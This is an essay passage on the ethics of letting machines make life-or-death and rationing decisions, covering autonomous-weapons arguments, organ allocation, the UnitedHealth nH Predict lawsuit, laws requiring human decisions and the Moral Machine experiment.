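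We can also test the intuition by imagining the sociopath in a transplant office. He feels nothing when a patient dies, but he likes order, so he offers each liver to the patient at the top of the published list. The patient in second place might dislike him and might deserve kinder treatment, but would have no obvious complaint about who got the liver. If there were no list and he had to weigh one patient's six years of waiting against another's eleven extra years of life, his indifference would matter much more, because nothing he cares about would lead him to treat either patient's loss as important. The intuition, like the requirement premise, is therefore strongest when the decider does the weighing.

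Acting for the right reasons is also different from understanding them. The racist soldier may understand why a country is entitled to defend itself against invaders, though that is not why he kills. Sliwa's Julie can't explain her choices, yet she acts for the right reasons all the time. Psychologists disagree about whether people like the sociopath fail to see moral reasons or see them and don't care. If he sees them and doesn't care, he would resemble Dishaw's hedge fund manager. So an argument that deciders must act for the right reasons does not by itself show that they must meet Hills's conditions for understanding.

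### Good agents and permissible acts

*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) objects that the principle behind both examples confuses what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. A lifeguard who rescues a drowning child only because he wants a medal is not very admirable, but he is right to rescue her. If the two soldiers kill only people whom a decent soldier would also have been justified in killing, perhaps their motives affect how we should judge the men but not whether the killings are permissible.

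Purves and colleagues make their argument more open to this objection by restating it in the philosopher Julia Markovits's terms. On her account, an act has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. They say that autonomous weapons cannot perform such acts. Dialysis machines can't either, but nobody concludes that hospitals should stop using them. Moral worth is a kind of credit that an agent earns, and a machine's inability to earn it doesn't show that using the machine is wrong.

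They can reply that a dialysis machine doesn't choose anyone, and that motives do affect how people judge official acts. We care, for example, what a police officer intends when she makes an arrest. That is true, but the cases that come to mind are arrests made from spite or prejudice, which again show that bad motives are objectionable. Condemning a machine on these grounds requires an example of an act that is wrong because it lacked a good motive, even though it had no bad one. The sociopathic soldier is meant to be that example, but distrust of him may explain our reaction just as well.

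### How much the objection weighs

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply, describes Purves and colleagues as concluding that deploying such weapons is impermissible even if they decide as well as people do. Their actual conclusion is weaker. They say they are not arguing for an absolute ban. They think there is a strong pro tanto reason against letting a weapon make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations could outweigh it, for instance if the weapon were significantly better than human soldiers because it made fewer mistakes. They don't say how much better it would have to be, so their argument does not settle whether fifteen fewer wrong targets in a hundred would be enough.

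Their discussion of landmines suggests how the weighing would work. An ordinary mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers add sensors so that it explodes under soldiers and spares civilians. The new mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept that this is a serious objection to the new mine that does not apply to the old one. They also think the new mine would be a moral improvement in one important respect, because it could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

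That is consistent, but it leads to an odd ranking of ways to allocate treatment. The objection would not apply to the draw from a hat in Los Angeles, which, like the old mine, picks people without comparing them. It would apply to a system that compared patients and weighed their claims, even if that system made better choices than the hat. A defender of the argument could accept this and say that the lives saved may outweigh the objection. But that is the halfway position between accepting and rejecting the requirement premise, so the best-known argument of this kind does not support the premise itself.

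### The people behind the weapon

Unlike the sociopath, who decides for himself whether to pull the trigger, an autonomous weapon may not make decisions of its own. Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that such a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not. If it is, it could guide itself by moral reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests, and people might wrong it by making it fight their wars. If it is not, its software only carries out decisions that people made earlier. Robillard thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures is carried out by software or by an office building full of workers, so the reasons to judge are those of the programmers and commanders. Robillard gives the full argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* and directs it against both of the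 arguments by Purves and colleagues.

A defender of the right-reasons argument could answer that a commander's reasons explain why she sent the weapon but not why it killed one man rather than another. She may not know that either man exists. But the same is true of an officer who orders the shelling of a barracks, and Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that critics have struggled to find a moral difference between autonomous weapons and long-distance weapons that people control. In allocation, not knowing who will be affected can even be an advantage, since officials who have never met the patients cannot write a rule to favour a friend.

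Robillard's argument fits the British liver score well. The score's developers chose to count years of life, other people can ask them why, and the score has no aims apart from theirs. The argument fits less well with a system that learned to weigh patients' claims from thousands of past decisions. A hospital might use such a system because it agrees with experienced doctors nine times out of ten. That may be a good reason to use it, but it doesn't explain why one patient should lose to another. Robillard accepts that what a weapon does may not match what any of its makers intended, and replies that this happens in all kinds of collective action. The Seattle committee's final choice may not have matched any one member's reasoning either, but a patient's family could in principle have asked each of the seven members for their reasons.

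Some systems may also fall between full agent and mere instrument. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. A robot that changed its conduct in response to criticism would be adjusting to moral considerations in some sense, but it wouldn't obviously have rights or interests. The requirement premise is hardest to apply to such a robot, because its makers did not do all the weighing in advance and it is unclear whether the robot can treat a death as a reason.

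### What carries over to rationing

A soldier kills someone who would otherwise have lived, whereas when two patients need the same liver, the one who doesn't get it dies of a disease the transplant service did not cause. Many people hold killing to a stricter standard than failing to save, so a requirement that is plausible for soldiers may be too demanding for hospitals. An army with nobody fit to choose targets can also hold its fire, and sometimes nobody will die as a result, but if a transplant service withholds the liver because nobody is fit to choose, both patients lose it.

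Some rationing comes closer to killing. In a pandemic, a hospital might take a ventilator from a patient who would have gone on breathing with it and give it to another with better prospects. Many people find this harder to accept than never having connected the first patient. If the people who ration treatment must ever act for the right reasons, that requirement is more likely to apply here than to deciding who is offered a liver first.

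Skerker and colleagues offer an argument that depends even more heavily on killing. They suggest that soldiers on both sides have a kind of contract in which each gives up the right not to be attacked by the other. Soldiers give up this right only to agents who can reason about moral considerations and understand why those considerations have authority. On this view, artificial agents "cannot understand the value of human life" because they have no projects of their own and no sense of their own mortality. A commander therefore cannot pass on to a machine the permission to attack that enemy soldiers gave her. Skerker and colleagues offer this argument to explain why many people find such weapons repugnant, and they do not expect it to persuade anyone who rejects the idea of the contract.

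This comes close to the three-step argument about life-and-death decisions, and it uses "understand" in the sense that makes the requirement premise most plausible. But the contract has no clear counterpart in a hospital. A patient on the waiting list never had a right to a particular liver, so he has not given one up. He has a claim to fair consideration, and he might insist that only a mortal being can consider him fairly. But he would need another argument for that, since the soldiers' contract concerns who may attack whom.

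Hospitals also act mostly through policies, and a hospital's reasons for a policy can matter much as a state's can. Purves and colleagues distinguish between an army that inevitably recruits a few sociopaths and a state that makes it a policy to send large numbers of them to war. They also imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy, so that their motives become partly its own. In medicine, Shaldon thought it desirable for dialysis patients to have private transport. Suppose one hospital requires it because patients without it keep missing treatment, and another requires it to keep out the poor. The same people would go without dialysis under either policy, but the second hospital would also be showing them contempt. This is a good case for requiring whoever adopts an allocation rule to have the right reasons, but it doesn't show that the computer applying the rule needs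 reasons too.

The reasons behind a policy also cannot settle whether it is fair. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of killer robots and argue that the central moral question is whether they redistribute risk fairly. The liver score moves risk between younger and older patients. Its developers could have had excellent motives and still put too much of that risk on younger patients.

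Purves and colleagues don't want their argument to rule out driverless cars. They say such cars would do better than human drivers by making fewer mistakes of fact and execution, not by having better moral judgement. Dombrovszki replies that a car may sometimes have to choose whom to hit, so if the comparison with the sociopath counts against weapons, it also counts against cars. This is a problem for anyone who wants an objection to weapons alone, but it makes the argument more relevant to rationing. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) say the decisions people are likely to hand over to machines include how to distribute benefits and burdens.

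A system for allocating organs is meant to save lives, like the car's safety features, but like the weapon, it chooses between people every time it is used, whereas a car might never have to. The objection would therefore apply to every liver the system allocated, though in each case the system's better choices might outweigh it. A health service that kept a person in charge because of this objection would have to decide how many additional deaths it would accept to have someone act for the right reasons.

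## Insurance algorithms and the claim to a human decision

The American insurer UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run version of Medicare. In its contracts, the company promised members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. In November 2023 the estates of two members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued the company. Their *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses it of using artificial intelligence "in place of real medical professionals" to refuse elderly patients care that it owed them.

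The case is about who pays for nursing care, but the plaintiffs say that some patients got worse or died after losing cover. They also rely on a kind of claim that the liver patients did not make, a right to a human decision. This is a person's right to have a human make certain decisions about them, even if a machine would decide just as well.

### What nH Predict estimates

Imagine a woman of 84 who breaks her hip. After surgery, she moves to a skilled nursing facility to learn to walk again. Medicare covers her stay only while she needs daily skilled care that she could not practically get elsewhere, so someone at the insurer has to keep checking whether she still does. If they decide she doesn't, she must leave or pay for the bed herself. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the plaintiffs say continuing care cost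 them up to $70,000.

naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, carries out these reviews. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, as a planning aid. Using past experience with similar patients, the tool estimates how long the woman will stay, how much function she will regain, how much help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve further care but cannot refuse it. When a coordinator cannot tell whether cover should continue, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. The company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

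Even if the company's account is accurate, the tool may affect how long she stays. Coordinators use it to help set the date of the next review, although the company says they rely on their own clinical judgement for the final schedule. If nH Predict predicts that the woman will go home after 17 days, her coordinator might review her case on day 16 instead of day 25. A physician who never saw the prediction could then refuse cover nine days before the case would otherwise have been reviewed.

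The plaintiffs describe a much cruder process, summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of physicians to decide how much care to cover, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. When a patient won an appeal, the company allegedly sent another refusal at once, so that patients had to keep appealing until they gave up. It also allegedly paid the few claims that got near the end of the appeals process, so that none could reach a court. The company denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions. In a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said the tool was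 only "used as a guide".

The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90 per cent of refusals are reversed when patients appeal, which is the best-known number in the case. They treat it as evidence that the company knew the tool was inaccurate. But they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of members appeal, according to *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. If both numbers are right, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would review the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong refusals could be well below 90 per cent. It could still be high, since very ill people often don't have the strength to appeal.

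### What the court had decided by late 2026

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. Federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans, so he could not use state law to decide whether the company's refusals were reasonable. He kept the claims that the company had broken its contract and its duty to perform it in good faith, because the court could settle those by reading the insurance documents. He also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the four levels of appeal that Medicare normally requires. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, and if they were, finishing the appeals would have been futile.

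The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth did what its documents said. The company could not answer it by showing that nH Predict had never made a mistake. If physicians had refused the same patients carelessly, that would not help the plaintiffs either. The company's lawyer, Nicholas Pappas (2025), wrote to Judge Tunheim asking for permission to seek reconsideration, because the company thought that even the contract claims would require the court to apply Medicare's rules. Tunheim refused, but confirmed that the claims covered only breaches of the contract's terms.

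The court's later *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also had to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, but not the source code. The order left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later in the case.

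That order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the most worrying fact in the record, but it does not show that the tool caused the increase. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and its software in the same month, so stricter reviewers alone could have produced the increase.

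The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 a magistrate judge allowed the company to amend its answer to add a filed-rate defence, which broadly prevents customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) had objected that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier. The judge also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. No court had yet found that nH Predict replaced anybody's judgement.

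### What the laws demand of the human

Medicare is now trying similar technology in its traditional, publicly run programme, which had rarely made doctors seek approval before treating a patient. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to last six years. Private companies use AI to check requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Only a licensed clinician may turn down a request. The trial excludes emergency care, so few of these decisions will be matters of life and death.

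The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. Requiring a human to decide does not remove this incentive, because the clinician who decides on a refusal works for a firm that can earn more by refusing.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires a human decision. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Medicare Advantage members in California probably can't use this law, because federal law overrides state rules for their plans. But in February 2024 Medicare told the insurers that run those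 plans that, although they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital, they could not end cover based on that prediction alone.

Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to, and limits these exceptions further when the decision uses health data. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

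In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the computer produces. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court held that the agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender drew strongly on it when choosing whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a prediction that an insurer's staff almost always followed could count as a decision, even if a physician signed every letter.

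Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that a person can oversee them effectively, though that person need not make each decision. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

So the 84-year-old would have a physician's decision under California's law, a claim against a purely automated decision under Article 22, and a supervisor able to step in under Article 14. These rules require the people making or overseeing the decision to have competence and authority, but not to understand what the patient stands to lose.

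### What a correct decision can leave out

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a person can be wronged by a machine's decision even if it is correct. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. People owe one another recognition respect.
2. When a decision affects someone's most basic interests, such as liberty or health, this respect requires a moral agent to bear the decision's moral weight.
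3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. Therefore, if an AI system makes the decision, the person is denied respect, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

For Susienka, bearing the moral weight of a decision means making the judgement one's own, aware of what it will mean for the particular person affected, and facing its consequences. She thinks a decision that will change another person's life "ought not leave us cold". A doctor who only passes on a computer's conclusion has not taken responsibility for it. Susienka argues that AI systems cannot take responsibility either, because they lack self-consciousness, emotion and human vulnerability. Even if an AI system could, she doubts that people should hand it duties that arise from their relationships with one another.

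This gives defenders of the requirement premise a reason why a lack of understanding could take away a decider's right to decide when a mediocre error rate does not. On Susienka's view, an error makes the decision worse, but deciding without appreciating the stakes denies the patient something she was owed whatever the result. Her argument also depends on relationships, above all those between doctors and patients, judges and defendants, and fellow citizens, while the right-reasons argument about weapons does not.

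It is less clear how much the insurer's physician owes the patient on this account. One of Susienka's examples is the refusal of life-saving treatment. But the physician at naviHealth may never have met the woman with the broken hip, and the doctor who has a relationship with her may be the one asking for more care. The argument applies best to the doctor treating the patient, who usually isn't the one refusing to pay.

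Susienka also objects to statistics, writing that "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". This goes too far. If the woman's own doctor thinks she needs two more weeks, he is judging from other patients he has treated for broken hips. He can also consider that she lives alone on the third floor and has already fallen once on the stairs. A prediction that leaves this out is incomplete, but a system could take account of it if someone entered it. Susienka's complaint would have to be that the system still did not recognise her as a person, however much information it had about her.

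She thinks the people who hand over such decisions lose something too, because they stop exercising their judgement and stop asking whether the rules they apply are good. A physician who has just refused a tenth patient who has nobody at home may start to wonder whether Medicare's criteria make sense. A prediction of length of stay won't prompt that question unless someone looks at the patients it affects.

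### Dignity and the right to a human decision

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, made a similar argument about killing in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council on lethal autonomous robots. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over life and death. He held that a human must make any decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. In later work, he connected this to the dignity of the person killed, who is processed as a target and has nobody to appeal to for mercy.

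Mercy has a smaller place in insurance than in war. A soldier can usually choose to spare an enemy, but a physician who paid for every patient he felt sorry for, regardless of the criteria, would break the rules that govern other members' cover. He can use his discretion in doubtful cases and listen to the patient. That may matter a great deal to the woman, but it is less than Heyns wanted for someone about to be killed.

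The philosopher John Tasioulas defends a right to a human decision in a wider range of cases. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he argues that how people reach a decision can matter as well as how good the decision is. A judge who sends someone to prison can take responsibility for the sentence before a fellow human being, which a machine could not do even if it were more accurate.

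Susienka names Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as advocates of the right, which is misleading about Huq. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines the main justifications for it, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the wider harms of automation, and concludes that none supports a general right. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Predictions are well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of patients given a 70 per cent chance of going home within three weeks do so. Huq's proposed right also addresses concerns about discrimination, privacy and fair procedure.

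The plaintiffs in Minnesota could use either idea. The right Huq describes would give them a complaint if nH Predict made the decisions and made them badly. Susienka's idea would give them one even if every refusal had been correct. But most of them presumably wanted more days of care, and the right Huq describes is better suited to getting those days, since a physician who bore the full weight of refusing the woman's cover could still be wrong about whether she was ready to go home.

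### Signatures and second looks

A human can also make the decision without feeling much of its weight. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A computer system had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. But an insurer could use the same method before treatment.

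Susienka would agree that a doctor who signs at that speed does not bear the weight of the decision, since she thinks that reporting a conclusion without endorsing it is not enough. But this argument also condemns many human decisions, because officials were signing refusals they had not read long before computers were involved. She needs to distinguish decisions that somebody has considered from decisions that nobody has, and a right to a human decision only partly captures that difference. A right to have the file read by someone with the time and power to change the decision would come closer.

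The physician owes the woman with the broken hip an honest look at her case, but it is hard to believe that he also owes her a sleepless night over it. She may get the same letter whether he lay awake over her case or signed in a second. Susienka could say that a careless physician wrongs her even if she never finds out, just as people can wrong a friend by mocking him when he is out of the room. But the comparison is limited, because a friend's attitudes are a large part of friendship, and she will never meet the physician.

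The draw from a hat in Los Angeles makes the difficulty worse. If a lottery can show patients recognition respect, then such respect does not require anyone to bear the weight of choosing each winner and loser. Susienka could reply that people chose the lottery and are responsible for it. But people also choose to adopt an algorithm and can be responsible for it, so she would have to explain why that is enough only for the lottery. Perhaps it is because a lottery involves no judgement about any patient, whereas a finding that the woman is ready to go home is a judgement about her, and she may reasonably want a person to take responsibility for it.

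Whether a second look changes anything is partly an empirical question. Susienka doubts that reviewers would overrule a system often, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they may turn into "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Several studies support her:

- Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled studies of software that advises on medical decisions. When the advice was wrong, people who received it were 26 per cent more likely to decide wrongly than people who did not.
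- Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people a simulated medical task with help from a biased system. They copied its mistakes and went on making them after the help had stopped.
- Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies ask of them.

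But people sometimes overrule algorithms. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that made judges consider a risk score when setting bail and favoured releasing defendants who scored low or moderate. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges often departed from the recommendation, and that the law's early effect faded as they returned to their old habits. A judge who ignores the score keeps her job, and she may fear that less than releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. An insurer's employee is in a weaker position, especially if the plaintiffs are right that UnitedHealth threatened to dismiss people who departed from the tool.

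A low rate of overruling is therefore hard to interpret. Reviewers may agree with a system because it is usually right, because they are tired, or because they are afraid to disagree. The useful test is whether they overrule it when it is wrong. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on pay and discipline, which could at least show whether its staff had reason to be afraid.

### The price of a human decider

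Human review can also make decisions worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. So letting physicians overrule an accurate system might lead to more deaths.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 patients would die if the system decided alone, and 32 if physicians could overrule it. Letting physicians overrule it would then add 1 in 500 to each patient's risk of death. A regulator who valued a statistical life at $10 million would price that added risk at $20,000. Few patients would spend $20,000 of their own money on a human decision, though it would not be irrational to accept some risk for one.

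Some evidence shows what people want, but none of it shows how many deaths they would accept to get it. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that people were less willing to use medical care from AI than from a human provider, largely because they expected a machine to neglect what was unique about them. Susienka makes a similar complaint about statistics. But respondents to the British survey on liver allocation cared more about accuracy and impartiality than about empathy. People may want whoever cares for them to treat them as individuals and still want a strict rule for allocating organs.

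Susienka allows that handing a decision to AI may sometimes be the best option. She would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, for instance if human judges in their country had a history of bias. Her argument is therefore pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh the right to a human decision. It leaves open whether two deaths in a thousand would be too many to accept for the sake of a human decision. She wants public discussion to settle which decisions the right should cover.

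Letting patients choose between a human decision and an algorithmic one is easier in insurance than in transplantation. If one member asks for a physician and another is content with the system, the insurer can satisfy both, because each request concerns only that member's own cover. Patients waiting for livers need a single ranking. If one of them insisted on a human decision, it would also affect patients who preferred the formula, because it would affect who got the liver.

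A service could also let the system decide and have a person explain the decision. The woman with the broken hip would hear it from someone who had read her file, could answer her questions and could send the case back if something was missing. Susienka would think this inadequate, because she wants the person who tells the patient to have made the decision. But it would give the woman more human attention than a signed letter does, and fewer people would die than if physicians could overrule the system freely, if the overruling is what causes the extra deaths.

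### Sparing people the burden

John Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, agrees with Susienka that these decisions weigh on people but draws the opposite conclusion, that it can be good if nobody has to carry that weight.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. People usually blame a machine's faults on whoever designed or controlled it, but a machine that learns from experience may do things that these people could neither predict nor control. The machine can't be blamed either. Most philosophers who write about such gaps want to close them or deny that they exist, but Danaher wants to keep some open.

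Danaher has in mind choices where every option leaves some obligation unmet, as when a doctor has one ventilator for two patients, aged 80 and 50. He uses Bernard Williams's comparison between conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire to explain why the unmet obligation remains after the choice. If a man believes he married on a Friday and then finds that the date was a Saturday, the mistaken belief goes away. If he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and picks Aruba, he still wants New York. The doctor's obligation to the patient she does not save similarly stays with her as regret, even if she made the best choice.

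According to Danaher, people can deal with such choices by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, passing it to somebody else, or making it themselves and living with the consequences. Passing it to another person only moves the burden. The Seattle doctors did this when they "dumped it" on seven members of the public, and the surgeon among them was left with his dreadful doubt. Present machines feel no distress, so Danaher thinks that people could delegate a tragic choice to one with less of this burden. They would have to accept that nobody bears responsibility for the outcome in the usual way.

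Ezio Di Nucci objects that the managers who hand over the decision remain responsible for what follows. Danaher answers with Raz's theory of authority. When two farmers take a dispute over a field to an arbitrator, they are responsible for going to her, but her ruling is not their decision. Likewise, a hospital could be blameless for adopting a system even if some of its choices are painful. The comparison is imperfect, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator to answer for her ruling, while there may be nobody to answer for a choice the hospital hands to a machine.

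Danaher admits that delegation has other drawbacks. People who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral decisions. Organisations may use a machine to escape blame for choices they were able to make themselves, which Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering. Danaher therefore wants tragic choices to be delegated only after open discussion, and only to systems that have proved reliable. He also suggests a public insurance fund that would pay victims of serious and unexpected harm without having to find someone at fault.

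Danaher's reply to a further objection is harder to accept. The objection is that programming a system can force people to state exactly how they trade one value against another, which may make a tragic choice more painful instead of less. He answers that designers could sometimes obscure the trade-off on purpose, since a human decision-maker's reasons are often obscure too. That would protect the doctors from blame but leave patients worse off. Sarah Meredith could find out how the liver formula used her age because someone had put the calculation on a web page. If the designers had hidden it to spare themselves discomfort, she could not have challenged it.

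Susienka and Danaher are partly concerned with different people, she with what the patient is owed and he with what the decider should have to endure. Both concerns can be genuine, and a hospital might partly address both by having a group share a decision or by supporting doctors afterward. But if Susienka is right that the patient has a claim on someone's full attention, the doctor's distress may be part of meeting that claim. Danaher would then have to show that the relief to doctors matters more than what patients lose.

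His argument is strongest for livers and ventilators, where saving one patient means leaving another untreated. It gives little support to an insurer that lets software end someone's nursing care. Whether the woman with the broken hip still needs daily skilled care may be hard to judge, but one answer is better than the other, and no other patient will die because she stays another week. If a physician is uneasy about refusing her, that may be a sign that he should look at her case again.

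## Systems built to copy human judgement

A computer feels no unease about refusing a patient, but it might still make the same choice as a good physician. If a system reproduces the judgement of people who understand what a life is, perhaps it doesn't matter that the system lacks that understanding.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, observe that many people are horrified by the idea of AI deciding who lives but don't object in the same way to AI that diagnoses diseases. One explanation they consider is that a machine cannot know what it is like to be a patient fighting to stay alive. They think designers could overcome some objections of this kind by building human concerns into the system. A program could learn to predict people's moral judgements but "need not endorse or even understand" them.

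This goes further than the defence of the British liver score, whose makers wrote the rule and could say what each part was for. Here people only make choices, and a program works out a rule that fits those choices, though nobody needs to have stated the rule or even noticed it.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices comes from an online game about self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) showed players a car whose brakes had failed and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. In one example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Each session had 13 accidents, which varied in whether the potential victims were human, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The accidents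 also varied in whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

The game collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely players were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the elderly, so players spared the younger group about three times in four when it faced an older one. The other very strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Players had weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*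 ranks the preference for high social status fifth of the nine by strength, just behind the preference for people who obey the law.

About 490,000 players also answered questions about themselves. Their sex, age, income, education, politics and religion affected how strong a preference was but never reversed it. Countries differed more and fell into three broad clusters. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* reports that players in the Western cluster were much more likely than other players to show a strong preference for saving more people.

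A carmaker that wanted to copy public judgement could turn these figures into a program. John Harris, the philosopher who raised the double jeopardy objection to quality-adjusted life-years, thinks that would be a serious mistake. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he describes the reasoning behind the experiment as follows:

1. Find out what "public morality" would prefer to happen.
2. Use this to claim that the preferences have popular acceptance, and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions.
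3. Presume that this agreement gives the preferences a moral licence.
4. Conclude that it is permissible to program cars to spare or condemn people outside them when those people's deaths would save the occupants.

Harris argues that the experiment fails at all four steps. This is somewhat unfair to Awad and colleagues, who say that policymakers should not necessarily follow public opinion, even on sparing children. They mainly want policymakers to know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to buy the cars or share the roads with them if they find the cars' ethical rules repugnant. That is a reason to run a survey, but it concerns what people will tolerate rather than what is right.

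The third step requires a preference to become a reason, and Harris is right that it can't become one merely by being common. A player who runs over the homeless man to save the executive has given no reason for doing so. If someone asked her why, she might give a bad reason, or be embarrassed and change her mind. A bad reason would be no better if a million players made the same choice. Harris also discusses *R v Dudley and Stephens*, the English case of 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to survive. A poll of Victorian sailors might well have supported them, but it would not have shown that the boy was obliged to accept being killed.

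The game also recorded a choice from players who thought no one was entitled to make it. A player who thought age should not count still had to pick one group, and could express that view only by ignoring age when she picked. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's team avoided this in their online survey about kidneys by letting people flip a coin instead of naming a patient.

Some ethicists would use such preferences only after screening them for bias, and only so far as they agree with the major ethical theories. That would remove the executive's advantage. But which preferences count would then depend heavily on the theories, and the people applying them would need to understand why giving weight to social status is a bias and giving weight to the number of lives is not.

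Nassim JafariNaimi objects to the choices themselves. *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017), published a year before the game's results, challenges the claim that society must accept algorithms that decide who dies in a crash to gain the promised safety of self-driving cars. In *Smart Cars/Moral Algorithms*, JafariNaimi calls for a concern for the people killed on the roads that goes beyond "false binary trade-offs" and recognises why some groups are more at risk than others. This concern could start with how cities are designed. Answers to a survey about which pedestrian to hit do not record the view that the road should have been safer.

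This argument is persuasive for cars, which rarely face a choice between exactly two groups of victims, but less so for a donor kidney, because the two patients are real and only one can have it. Even in medicine, though, a shortage is not always permanent, as the end of dialysis selection in Seattle showed.

### The German commission's refusal

In June 2017, before Awad and colleagues published their results, a German government commission rejected building some of these preferences into self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up its rules at the transport minister's request. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research organisation, the rules put human life ahead of damage to property and, when an accident is unavoidable, forbid any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

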